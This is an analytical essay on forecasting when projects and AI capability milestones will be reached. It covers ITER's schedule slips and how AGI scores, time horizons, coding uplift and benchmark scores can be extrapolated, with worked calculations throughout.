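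The explanation is reasonable, and it means the size of the delay depends on the milestone. First operation moved nine years, from 2025 to 2034. Full magnetic energy moved three years, from 2033 to 2036, and operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for ITER's main experiments, moved four, from 2035 to 2039. But the change also removed the end point used to calculate the 75.8%, so nobody can update that figure.

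In July 2026, ITER installed the sixth of nine vessel sectors almost six months ahead of its new plan, and it expects to install the last in mid-2027 instead of December (ITER, 2026). The final sector reached the site in October, but 24 Kanal's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула* still gives 2034, 2036 and 2039 for the three later milestones.

Юрьева, in *Лихачев оценил готовность реакторного комплекса ИТЭР в 85%*, reports that the head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, put construction of the reactor complex at 85% in November 2026. This figure and the 75.8% figure for the end of 2021 measure different work, so a line through them, which reaches 100% in late 2034, matches the official date only by coincidence.

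### Counting only verified work

Counting a task only after it has passed a test that would have exposed a fault can greatly overestimate the time remaining. In the drawing example, faults take seven months to appear, so by month 10 only the 300 drawings from the first three months have had that test. Of those, 210 are right. A manager who counts only these 210 reports 21%, and the formula then gives 38 more months instead of the actual 13.

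A better method is to estimate the quality of the untested work from the tested work. If 30% of the old drawings were faulty, the recent ones are probably about as bad, which gives the correct figure of 70%. Cooper recommends a similar calculation from a project's revision records. If 500 drawings have gone through a first revision and 350 of them needed a second, the quality of the first revision was 1 − 350/500, or 0.3.

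Cooper also describes a firm that began testing its product much earlier. It spent more on tests but less on the project as a whole, and it could promise more dependable launch dates. Its managers found the early discoveries "a bit 'scary'" at first.

This works less well for a first-of-a-kind technology, because nobody has a list of the faults to test for. ITER's engineers measured the position of the first vessel section very precisely, but those measurements could not reveal cracks in the cooling pipes. Other faults appear only when the whole machine runs. ITER now plans to cool some of its magnets to their operating temperature before installing them, which should expose certain faults years earlier, but it cannot do the same for the complete reactor.

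### Forecasting from finished projects

Managers can also base a forecast on how long similar projects took, rather than on the details of their own. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes this method, reference-class forecasting, as a remedy for the planning fallacy. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky identified this fallacy, which is the tendency to underestimate time and cost. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their results, and decides where the new project belongs in it.

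Planners first used the method in 2004 to estimate the cost of a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) reports that their initial estimate was £320 million. Using the record of earlier projects, they raised it to £357 million for a 50% risk of overrun, or £400 million for a 20% risk.

Ford and Sterman quote a senior manager whose firm's products took 225% of the projected time on average, with a standard deviation of 85%. At that firm, a product planned for 12 months should take about 27 months, and anything from 17 to 37 months is within one standard deviation.

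Rattlesnake took 238% of its planned time and Python took 177%, so both fall within that range. This is a weak test, since Ford and Sterman chose the two projects as examples of the syndrome. But in week 34 of Rattlesnake, the firm's average would have implied a finish in week 77, which is much closer to week 81, when the chip was ready, than the week 43 implied by the progress fraction.

The method needs a class of similar projects, which a first-of-a-kind technology may not have. ITER's reactor has nearly ten times the volume and weight of the largest existing machine of its type. A forecaster could compare it with smaller fusion experiments, nuclear power stations or large scientific instruments, and might get a different date from each. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) defends the method as the more realistic one for most projects, but concedes that choosing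 the class is partly an art and that the method can miss outcomes with no precedent. A class of finished projects also leaves out abandoned ones, which may be numerous when a technology is new.

### Tracking how fast the finish date slips

A project's own announcements provide one more source of evidence. The slip rate, s, is the number of years by which the planned finish moves back for each year that passes. If the plan shows R years to go, and each year brings the finish only 1 − s years closer, then

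time left = R / (1 − s)

In 1997 NASA planned to launch the James Webb Space Telescope in 2007. By 2003 the planned date was 2011, according to explain xkcd's *2014*, a reader-written guide to a webcomic. The date had slipped four years in six. At that rate, the remaining eight years of the plan would have taken 24, with a launch in 2027. The telescope launched in December 2021, about five years before this corrected forecast and more than ten years after the official one.

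Later the correction made the forecast worse. The comic itself, xkcd's *JWST Delays* (2018), fitted a line to all the planned dates up to 2018, again with a slope of about two-thirds, and arrived at "Late 2026?" NASA's planned date at that point, 2021, was right. The slips became much smaller once the telescope was nearly ready.

The projected date also depends on the curve fitted to past delays. In a comment on NASA Watch's *Two ways of looking at Webb Space Telescope delays*, a reader recalls an astronomer who plotted the Hubble telescope's delays shortly before its launch. A straight line gave a launch date much later than the official one, and a quadratic curve implied that Hubble would never launch.

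The slip rate also gives no warning while faults are hidden. In the drawing example, the projected finish stays at month 10 for the first seven months. From month 11 to month 17, it slips by slightly more than a month each month. When s is 1 or more, the formula gives no finish date.

According to Physics World, ITER's planned first operation was 2019 as of 2011, 2025 as of 2016, and 2034 as of 2024. The date slipped 15 years in 13 years, and if that rate continued, the reactor would never run. But the milestone also changed, because the machine planned for 2034 will be much more complete than the one planned for 2025. The date for operation with deuterium and tritium slipped only four years between 2016 and 2024, to 2039. If it kept slipping by half a year per year, that milestone would arrive in 2054. Neither date has moved since 2024, so a forecaster who used only the last two years would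 accept 2034 and 2039.

Two years without a slip is weak evidence that ITER is on schedule, because the project changes its official dates only when it adopts a new plan. The 2025 date stayed in the plan until 2024, although management had known for almost four years that the project would miss it. A company that has developed fifty chips can check how its past delays usually turned out, but ITER has no comparable record because nobody has yet finished a reactor like it.

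## Scores that average many abilities

A single number for a milestone with many parts can easily fail premise 5, that the measure covers everything the milestone needs. ITER's overall percentage kept rising on schedule while a few late parts delayed the whole machine. In AI, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calculates an AGI score as an average over ten mental abilities, with 100% meaning AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scores 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 57%.

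### How the AGI score is built

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To test for this, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard list has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical and sensory abilities, such as touch and smell, and derived the ten they test from the rest.

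Each ability is worth 10 percentage points, which the paper divides among narrower skills. For example, the 10 points for long-term memory storage are 4 for linking new information, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. In one sample question, the AI has to name a person it met yesterday. The paper describes tasks without prescribing specific questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time.

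| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Points GPT-5 lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
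| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still gave scores for these two models only.

The paper acknowledges that equal weights are one choice among many. How it divides the abilities also affects the total. The list of 16 treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two, and GPT-5 is weak at both. Merging them and averaging over nine equally weighted abilities would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%.

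### The case for a fixed definition

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) argues that forecasts of AGI are hard to compare without a testable definition, and Adam Khoja is a co-author of one. In October 2025, the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy put AGI about a decade away. A month earlier, Jack Clark of Anthropic had predicted AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in many disciplines by the end of 2026 or 2027. The two men may disagree about how fast AI is improving, or they may have different milestones in mind. If both had predicted when AI would reach the same AGI score, any gap between their dates would come from a disagreement about the pace of progress.

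Setting the list of abilities in advance also makes it harder to move the end point. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system cannot pass by excelling at a favourable subset, because the ten abilities come from existing psychology and nobody can narrow the list after seeing the results without declaring a revision.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may still give the same system different scores. They also say that 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than having a college degree, so presumably many well-educated adults would score lower. They leave physical work out of their definition and make no prediction about jobs, so a forecast of the AGI score is not a forecast of automation. But they state these limits explicitly, unlike most people who use the term AGI.

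### How an average hides a missing ability

GPT-5 scores zero for long-term memory storage, yet its total is above 50%. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strengths make up for the complete absence of an essential ability. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% with no memory storage and still be severely limited by its "amnesia". They therefore recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

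Averaging is less misleading for people, because those who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on the others. AI systems used to show a similar pattern. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models' scores on four tests in 2023 and 2024. That share fell to 64% after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so an average score is now a weaker guide to what a particular model can do.

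Fourati's remedy is the generalised mean. Let s₁ to sₙ be the scores for n abilities, each between 0 and 1. For any number p other than zero,

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

and for p = 0, M is the geometric mean, the nth root of all the scores multiplied together. The value of p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary (arithmetic) mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the lowest scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score alone. A system with scores of 100% and 25% on two abilities has an arithmetic mean of 62.5%, a geometric mean of 50% and a harmonic mean of 40%.

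Because nobody knows which p is right, Fourati also averages M(p) over all values from −1 to 1. This combined measure gives GPT-5 24%.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | Near 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Combined measure | 7% | 24% |

The 58% total comes from an error in the first version of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. Its summary table listed five points for GPT-5's working memory, but its detailed table listed four (two for text, one for images and one for combining the senses). The later version corrects the summary to four points and the total to 57%. With the corrected working memory score, the geometric mean falls from 16% to 15%.

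### Testing the stricter measure

Multiplying anything by zero gives zero, so GPT-5's true geometric mean is 0%. Fourati gets 16% by replacing every zero with a floor of 10⁻⁶, or one millionth. The nine other scores multiply to about 0.0091, and the calculation is

(0.0091 × 10⁻⁶)^(1/10) ≈ 0.16

With a floor of 10⁻³, the same test results give 31%. Each thousandfold increase in the floor roughly doubles the geometric mean.

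| Floor | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 16% | 0.001% | 24% |
| 10⁻³ | 31% | 1% | 29% |
| 10⁻² | 39% | 9% | 36% |

Fourati describes the floor as the lowest ability that a test can detect. But the published scores come in whole points, each worth a tenth of the full score for an ability. A floor of 10⁻⁶ is 100,000 times smaller than that, and the data give no reason to prefer it to 10⁻³ or 10⁻². The combined measure varies less than the geometric mean over this range of floors, but it still rises from 24% to 36%.

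The geometric mean is also very sensitive to the first point gained in a missing ability. If GPT-5 gained one of the ten points for memory storage, its arithmetic mean would rise from 58% to 59%, but its geometric mean would jump from 16% to 50%. The other nine points would raise the geometric mean by only 13 more percentage points.

As outside support for the 24% figure, Fourati says it is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This match is weak evidence because there are so many tests to choose from. On the 17 tests listed elsewhere in the paper, the next model, GPT-5.1, scored from 1% to 94%.

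It is harder to say whether a zero should count so heavily. A blind person who got full marks for everything except vision would have an arithmetic mean of 90%, but a geometric mean, with Fourati's floor, of only 25%. That seems too low as a measure of the person's general intelligence. Someone who cannot form any new memories is much more seriously impaired, yet the formula would give them the same 25%. Fourati is right that some abilities are essential, but the choice of p cannot settle which ones. Researchers have to find that out by studying what people and machines can do without them.

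The stricter measure also depends on which tests it includes. When Fourati applied it to the 17 tests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%. None of those tests measures whether a model keeps learning over days or weeks, so no zero for that ability lowered the score. Fourati warns that no percentage reflects progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

### Why no average gives a date

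Every mean in the family equals 100% when and only when all ten abilities are complete. The means differ only before that point, but a progress-fraction argument relies on those intermediate scores.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months later. A straight line through their scores reaches 100% at very different times, depending on the measure.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Date of 100% on a straight line |
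|---|---|---|---|
| AGI score | 27% | 57% | Early 2029 |
| Geometric mean, floor 10⁻³ | 4% | 31% | 2031 |
| Combined measure, floor 10⁻⁶ | 7% | 24% | 2036 |
| Geometric mean, floor 10⁻⁶ | 0.2% | 16% | 2038 |

These dates span almost ten years, even though they use the same end point and, apart from the one-point correction, the same test results. Changing the floor alone accounts for seven of those years.

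Even with the best measure, some points would be harder to gain than others. Of the 30 points gained between GPT-4 and GPT-5, 10 were for vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing because it could not take in images or sound. Of the 43 points still missing, 23 are for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, and GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4 on any of these. If each ability were extrapolated in a straight line, those three would never reach full marks.

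A milestone that needs every part arrives with the slowest one. If T₁ to T₁₀ are the dates on which the ten abilities reach full marks, the date of AGI on this definition is

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, T₁₀)

Suppose nine of the ten abilities are complete in two years, but memory storage stays at zero until a discovery in year twelve. The AGI score would be 90% for ten years. Someone who looked at the average in year two would expect it to reach 100% very soon.

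Some evaluators avoid averages for this reason. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) compares an AI system with a sample of people on each of ten mental faculties and tests, for example, whether it beats the median person on all ten. This works well for judging whether a system has reached that standard but poorly for measuring its progress, because the result stays "no" until the system passes on its weakest faculty.

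### Listing the gaps instead

Khoja and Hiscott forecast the AGI score differently. They set aside the abilities where models already match people, list those where GPT-5 loses many points, and judge which of three kinds of advance each one needs. Routine research and engineering bring steady improvement. A standard breakthrough is on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. A paradigm shift changes the whole field, as pretrained Transformers (the kind of neural network behind today's language models) did.

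| Gap | Points missing | Evidence in October 2025 | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 6 | 70.8% on a test of spatial reasoning, against 88.9% for people; the best models barely beat chance at spotting physically impossible videos | Routine |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 3 | Top models do 15 to 40 points better on visual puzzles when they get them as text | Routine |
| Auditory processing | 4 | A start-up's voice models outperform those of the largest companies | Routine |
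| Speed | 7 | Faster than people at text, slower at some tasks with images, sound or a computer | Routine |
| Working memory | 6 | 59.7% on a test of spatial memory, up from 38.8% for GPT-4o but below people | Routine |
| Memory retrieval | 6 | False answers to over 30% of questions on a factual test, though Anthropic's models gave far fewer | Routine |
| Memory storage | 10 | No lasting learning after training | Standard breakthrough |

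They put nothing in the paradigm-shift class. Khoja forecasts a 50% chance that a company will release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

The 95% threshold is well chosen because a system that loses fewer than 5 points in total must get more than half marks for every ability. With a 90% threshold, a system could pass while completely lacking one ability, if it scored well enough on the others.

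The list also lets critics challenge a particular judgement. The weakest entry is probably the understanding of physical events in video. Khoja and Hiscott class this gap as routine mainly because general improvements in AI tend to help with many tasks at once, but they mention that researchers such as Yann LeCun think it may need more fundamental advances. Moving it into a harder class would change the forecast, and readers could trace the change to that judgement.

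The step from the classes to the dates is less clear, because the article doesn't estimate how long a standard breakthrough takes. The 50% and 80% are therefore Khoja's judgement rather than calculated from the table. If the seven gaps closed independently, each would need a 90% chance of closing by the end of 2028 for all seven to have a 48% chance. To reach 80% by the end of 2030, each would need about 97%. The real requirement is somewhat lower, because a score above 95% leaves room for a few missing points and because the gaps are connected. For example, Khoja and Hiscott think that poor vision explains much of the remaining weakness in reasoning, so one improvement could close both gaps.

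The forecast is also close to what the average alone would have given. A straight line through the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 crosses 95% around September 2028. Khoja and Hiscott's argument is better, but it gives a similar date, so an arrival in 2028 would not show which method is more reliable.

### The gap list against later models

Several of the gaps have narrowed since October 2025, as Khoja and Hiscott expected. They had named screenshots as a type of image that models found hard. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11.4% on a test of understanding computer screens, one of the tests Fourati lists. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scored 72.7%. On a test of recalling facts, the score rose from 54.5% to 72.1%. Such large gains from one model to the next support classing these gaps as routine.

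Reasoning has improved too. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, the ability to work out unstated rules from feedback. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, on ARC-AGI-3 GPT-6 Astra needed on average about half as many actions per level as people, although the test's organisers caution that its closed puzzles are much simpler than the real world.

The evidence on memory storage is less encouraging. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the coming GPT-6 that "people want memory". Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra, released a year later, can invent its own notation for an unfamiliar environment but discards it afterwards and cannot build on it in the next task. The memory storage score is meant to measure this ability. Fourati had given a hypothetical "GPT-6?" 30% for memory storage and left every other score unchanged, which would raise the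 geometric mean from 16% to 55%. If the actual model still scores zero, its AGI score cannot exceed 90%, however well it does on everything else.

Whether it scores zero depends partly on the grader. A model that saves notes and looks them up the next day could name the person it met yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover a weakness, and they argue that looking up facts in a database is no substitute for learning. But the boundary is not obvious, since they allowed GPT-5 to reason in writing before it answered, which also helps a model past its limits. Up to 10 points of the total would depend on whether the grader gave credit for the notes.

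Workarounds also affect how much the bottleneck matters in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues expected that loading ever more text into a model's working memory would fail for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra can already work alone for several days, though not reliably, on tasks that combine different kinds of work. If notes and longer working memories keep extending that period, AI could do a large share of skilled computer work while its AGI score remains at or below 90%. In that case, an employer or government that waited for a score of 95% before preparing would be too late.

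## Placing a capability threshold on a measured trend

The AGI score has a built-in end point of 100%, but most indicators of AI progress don't. To forecast when AI will be able to do a particular job, a forecaster has to estimate both how fast an indicator will grow and what value it will have when AI can do the job. Past data can help estimate the growth rate, but nobody has yet observed the indicator at the threshold.

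The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, faces both problems with a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to make that choice as an experiment, so the group tracks quantities that people can measure or at least estimate. Its August 2026 update uses the time horizon of AI systems, coding uplift, and the revenue of the leading AI company.

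### Time horizon and revenue

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single test was both easy enough for GPT-2, an early language model, and hard enough for the models of 2025. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and used human working time to put them on one scale. The tasks range from software steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems that can occupy an expert for eight hours.

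The AI Futures Project originally based its forecast on this measure and, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The project now gives more weight to uplift, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. Software engineers fix small bugs in an hour but also maintain large programs for years, and the project is unsure whether any finite time horizon would correspond to the milestone.

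The rate of growth is uncertain too. METR first estimated that time horizons double every 7 months, while *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025. The table starts from 12 hours, the figure Huxiu gave for GPT-6 Astra.

| Time horizon assumed for the Automated Coder | Doublings needed | Months, at 3.5 per doubling | Months, at 7 per doubling |
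|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (160 hours) | 3.7 | 13 | 26 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 26 | 52 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.7 | 37 | 75 |

The answers range from about one year to more than six. Requiring a stricter success rate of 80% lengthens all of them, because GPT-6 Astra then starts from 70 minutes instead of 12 hours. That adds 3.4 doublings, or another one to two years.

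Forecasters also disagree about whether the doublings will themselves get faster. Suppose the next one takes 3.5 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

3.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 35 months

On the accelerating trend, the time horizon would pass every finite value in under three years, sooner than a steady trend would reach ten working years. The first three doublings would take 9.5 months instead of 10.5, so the two trends would be hard to tell apart with a year of data.

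Revenue is easier to measure. The AI Futures Project relates it to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index is now rising by about 15 points a year. But the project has to guess what a company's revenue would be when it reached the Automated Coder milestone, and it acknowledges that revenue also depends on factors other than capability, such as profit margins and the share of computing power used to serve customers.

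The growth rate also depends on which company leads. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The AI Futures Project expects growth to slow and uses a rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

### Working the uplift model

A coding uplift of 1x means AI does not speed up software engineers, so the project's simple model tracks the uplift minus 1 and assumes that this difference doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, gave median estimates of 2x for the current uplift, 20x for the uplift of an Automated Coder, and 5 months for the doubling time.

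1. The uplift minus 1 is now 2 − 1 = 1, and at the threshold it is 20 − 1 = 19.
2. Getting from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings.
3. At 5 months each, these take about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

For a present uplift u, a threshold U and a doubling time d, the general formula is

time left = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

On a linear scale, AI has covered only about 5% of the distance from 1x to 20x. In the model, uplift rose from 1.5x to 2x over the last five months. If it kept rising by 0.1 a month, going from 2x to 20x would take 15 years.

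A logarithmic scale does not give a better progress fraction here. Subtracting 1 from the starting uplift of 1x gives zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the starting point would be infinitely far back. The model works without a progress fraction because it uses only the remaining distance and the doubling time.

| Input changed | New value | Months left | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
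| None | | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift (2x) | 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| | 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| | 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time (5 months) | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| | 10 months | 42 | February 2030 |
| Threshold (20x) | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| | 100x | 33 | May 2029 |

For errors of the same relative size, an error in the doubling time affects the forecast most. If the true doubling time is twice the estimate, the wait doubles and the forecast is off by 21 months. If the uplift minus 1 is off by a factor of two, either now or at the threshold, the forecast is off by only one doubling time, or 5 months.

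This is why the project prefers uplift to time horizon. Its full model puts the threshold at 32x rather than 20x, which adds less than four months. Even a threshold of 100x, which would cut the linear progress fraction from 5% to 1%, adds only a year.

The present uplift matters more than its place in the formula suggests, because estimates of it vary so much. They range from 1.04x to 4x, so the uplift minus 1 ranges from 0.04 to 3, a factor of 75. That is more than six doublings, or 31 months.

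The doubling time is also weakly supported, because the survey trend behind it has only two points. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25x with one model in September 2025 and 4x with another seven months later. The uplift minus 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings and implies a doubling time of 2 months. The second model, Mythos Preview, was well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this raises the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly because two researchers he respects thought growth was slower.

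The same two surveys cannot show whether growth is exponential. A straight line through them reaches 20x about 41 months after the second, in September 2029. Uncorrected exponential growth would have reached 20x about five months after the second, in September 2026, but in October Anthropic was still using AI mainly to assist its researchers.

The surveys also differ in method. The 1.25x is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x is a geometric mean. If the first survey's geometric mean had been 1.5x, the corrected doubling time would be almost 5 months instead of 3.5.

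### How much AI speeds up engineers now

The lowest estimates come from a METR study of developers, which found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought these figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

The 4x productivity figure from Anthropic's April 2026 survey is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but each did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post considers this very unlikely. METR (2026) also found that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions about their own work, though it still considers surveys a useful complement to other evidence.

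The estimates disagree partly because they measure how much AI speeds up different kinds of work. Suppose an engineer spends half the week coding, and AI makes that half four times as fast. The week's work now takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 weeks, so the engineer is only 1.6 times as fast overall. This is close to researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x, which covered all the labour in AI research, not just coding.

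Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa applied several standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all of the models imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

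One reply to Kwa shows how much depends on the models. Suppose research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and each used to take half of a researcher's time. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could do only twice as much of the other work and would need only twice as much code. Eight times as much code must then mean that people use it differently, for example to test many more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

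The gap between code and results has since widened. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's daily code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. In October, staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If coding uplift were really 12x and doubled every 3.5 months, the Automated Coder would arrive in about January 2027.

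METR collected the October figures from informal polls and treated them as very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR did so because staff put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

Uplift may also fail to measure the autonomy that the milestone requires, since engineers who report a large uplift still direct the AI and catch its mistakes. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that a company without engineers would still need managers who understand code, and asked where it would find them. The reader suggested measuring autonomy more directly by looking at how much coding experience people have at small companies that successfully release software.

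### Whether agreement among the indicators is independent evidence

The three indicators gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project found surprising and somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo called the methods independent and became slightly more confident, noting that he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head.

The project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. One of them, Eli Lifland, also looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs.

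Even with unbiased forecasters, the three methods would share many errors. The project feeds all three into the same larger model, so a mistake in how that model forecasts improvements in computing power and algorithms moves all three dates. The data also overlap. The uplift figures rely heavily on Anthropic's staff, and the revenue figures on Anthropic's sales. An AI model that is unusually good at coding lengthens the time horizon, helps the staff and attracts customers.

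A calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose each method's date has a typical error of 12 months. If the errors are independent, the average of the three has a typical error of 12/√3, or about 7 months. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the typical error is

12 × √[(1 + 2 × 0.8) / 3] ≈ 11 months

Adding two more methods has then removed only one month of error.

The indicators can be tested better when they diverge. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that the company's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about 4.4-fold and less than half its earlier pace. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic was by then improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. Mowshowitz attributes the slower sales growth partly to stronger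 competitors and to the way Anthropic retains customers' data, neither of which is much evidence of when AI will replace programmers.

The forecasters' medians have been less stable than the agreement might suggest. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months. In August a third forecaster, Brendan, judged the combined model too confident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

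### Scores near zero and scores near 100%

A forecaster without a trend may look only at the latest test score. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test set in unfamiliar, game-like environments. At release, people could solve all of it, while frontier models scored under 1%. The first ARC test came out in 2019, so a forecaster who treated 1% as six years of progress would have expected the rest to take almost 600 more years.

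By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models.

Scores can rise this fast even when the underlying ability improves steadily. Suppose a model's odds of solving a task start at 1 to 99 and triple every month.

| Month | Odds of success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21% |
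| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71% |
| 6 | 729 to 99 | 88% |

The score gains 2 points in the first month and 26 in the fifth, although the odds grow by the same factor in both. A month before the table starts, the score would have been 0.3%, and a year before, about one success in 50 million attempts. Both round to 0%, so from a score near zero we can tell that a system is below the range of the test, but not how far below. The score may stay near zero for a long time, as the score for long-term memory storage did from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

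The opposite mistake is to treat a full score as proof that AI can do the job. Second Thoughts points out that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. Answering set questions about a passage was a small part of what people meant by understanding text.

ARC-AGI-3 could mislead in the same way. A system that works out the rules of a new game has an ability that a software engineer needs, but engineers also have to find out what customers want and decide when a program is good enough to release. A forecaster who uses the test as an indicator also has to choose between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores. In the adapted set-up, the test can't register any more improvement, while in the standard one the model is still almost a third short of full marks.

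### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for the company's own research, which it can meet in either of two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, within a factor of five. Or the company could "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, provided that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

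Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. In its example, a company's effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, threefold from more hardware and threefold from better algorithms. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year (9 × 9), so the doubling is on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, so even an exact figure for the productivity gain could not show whether the company had met the threshold.

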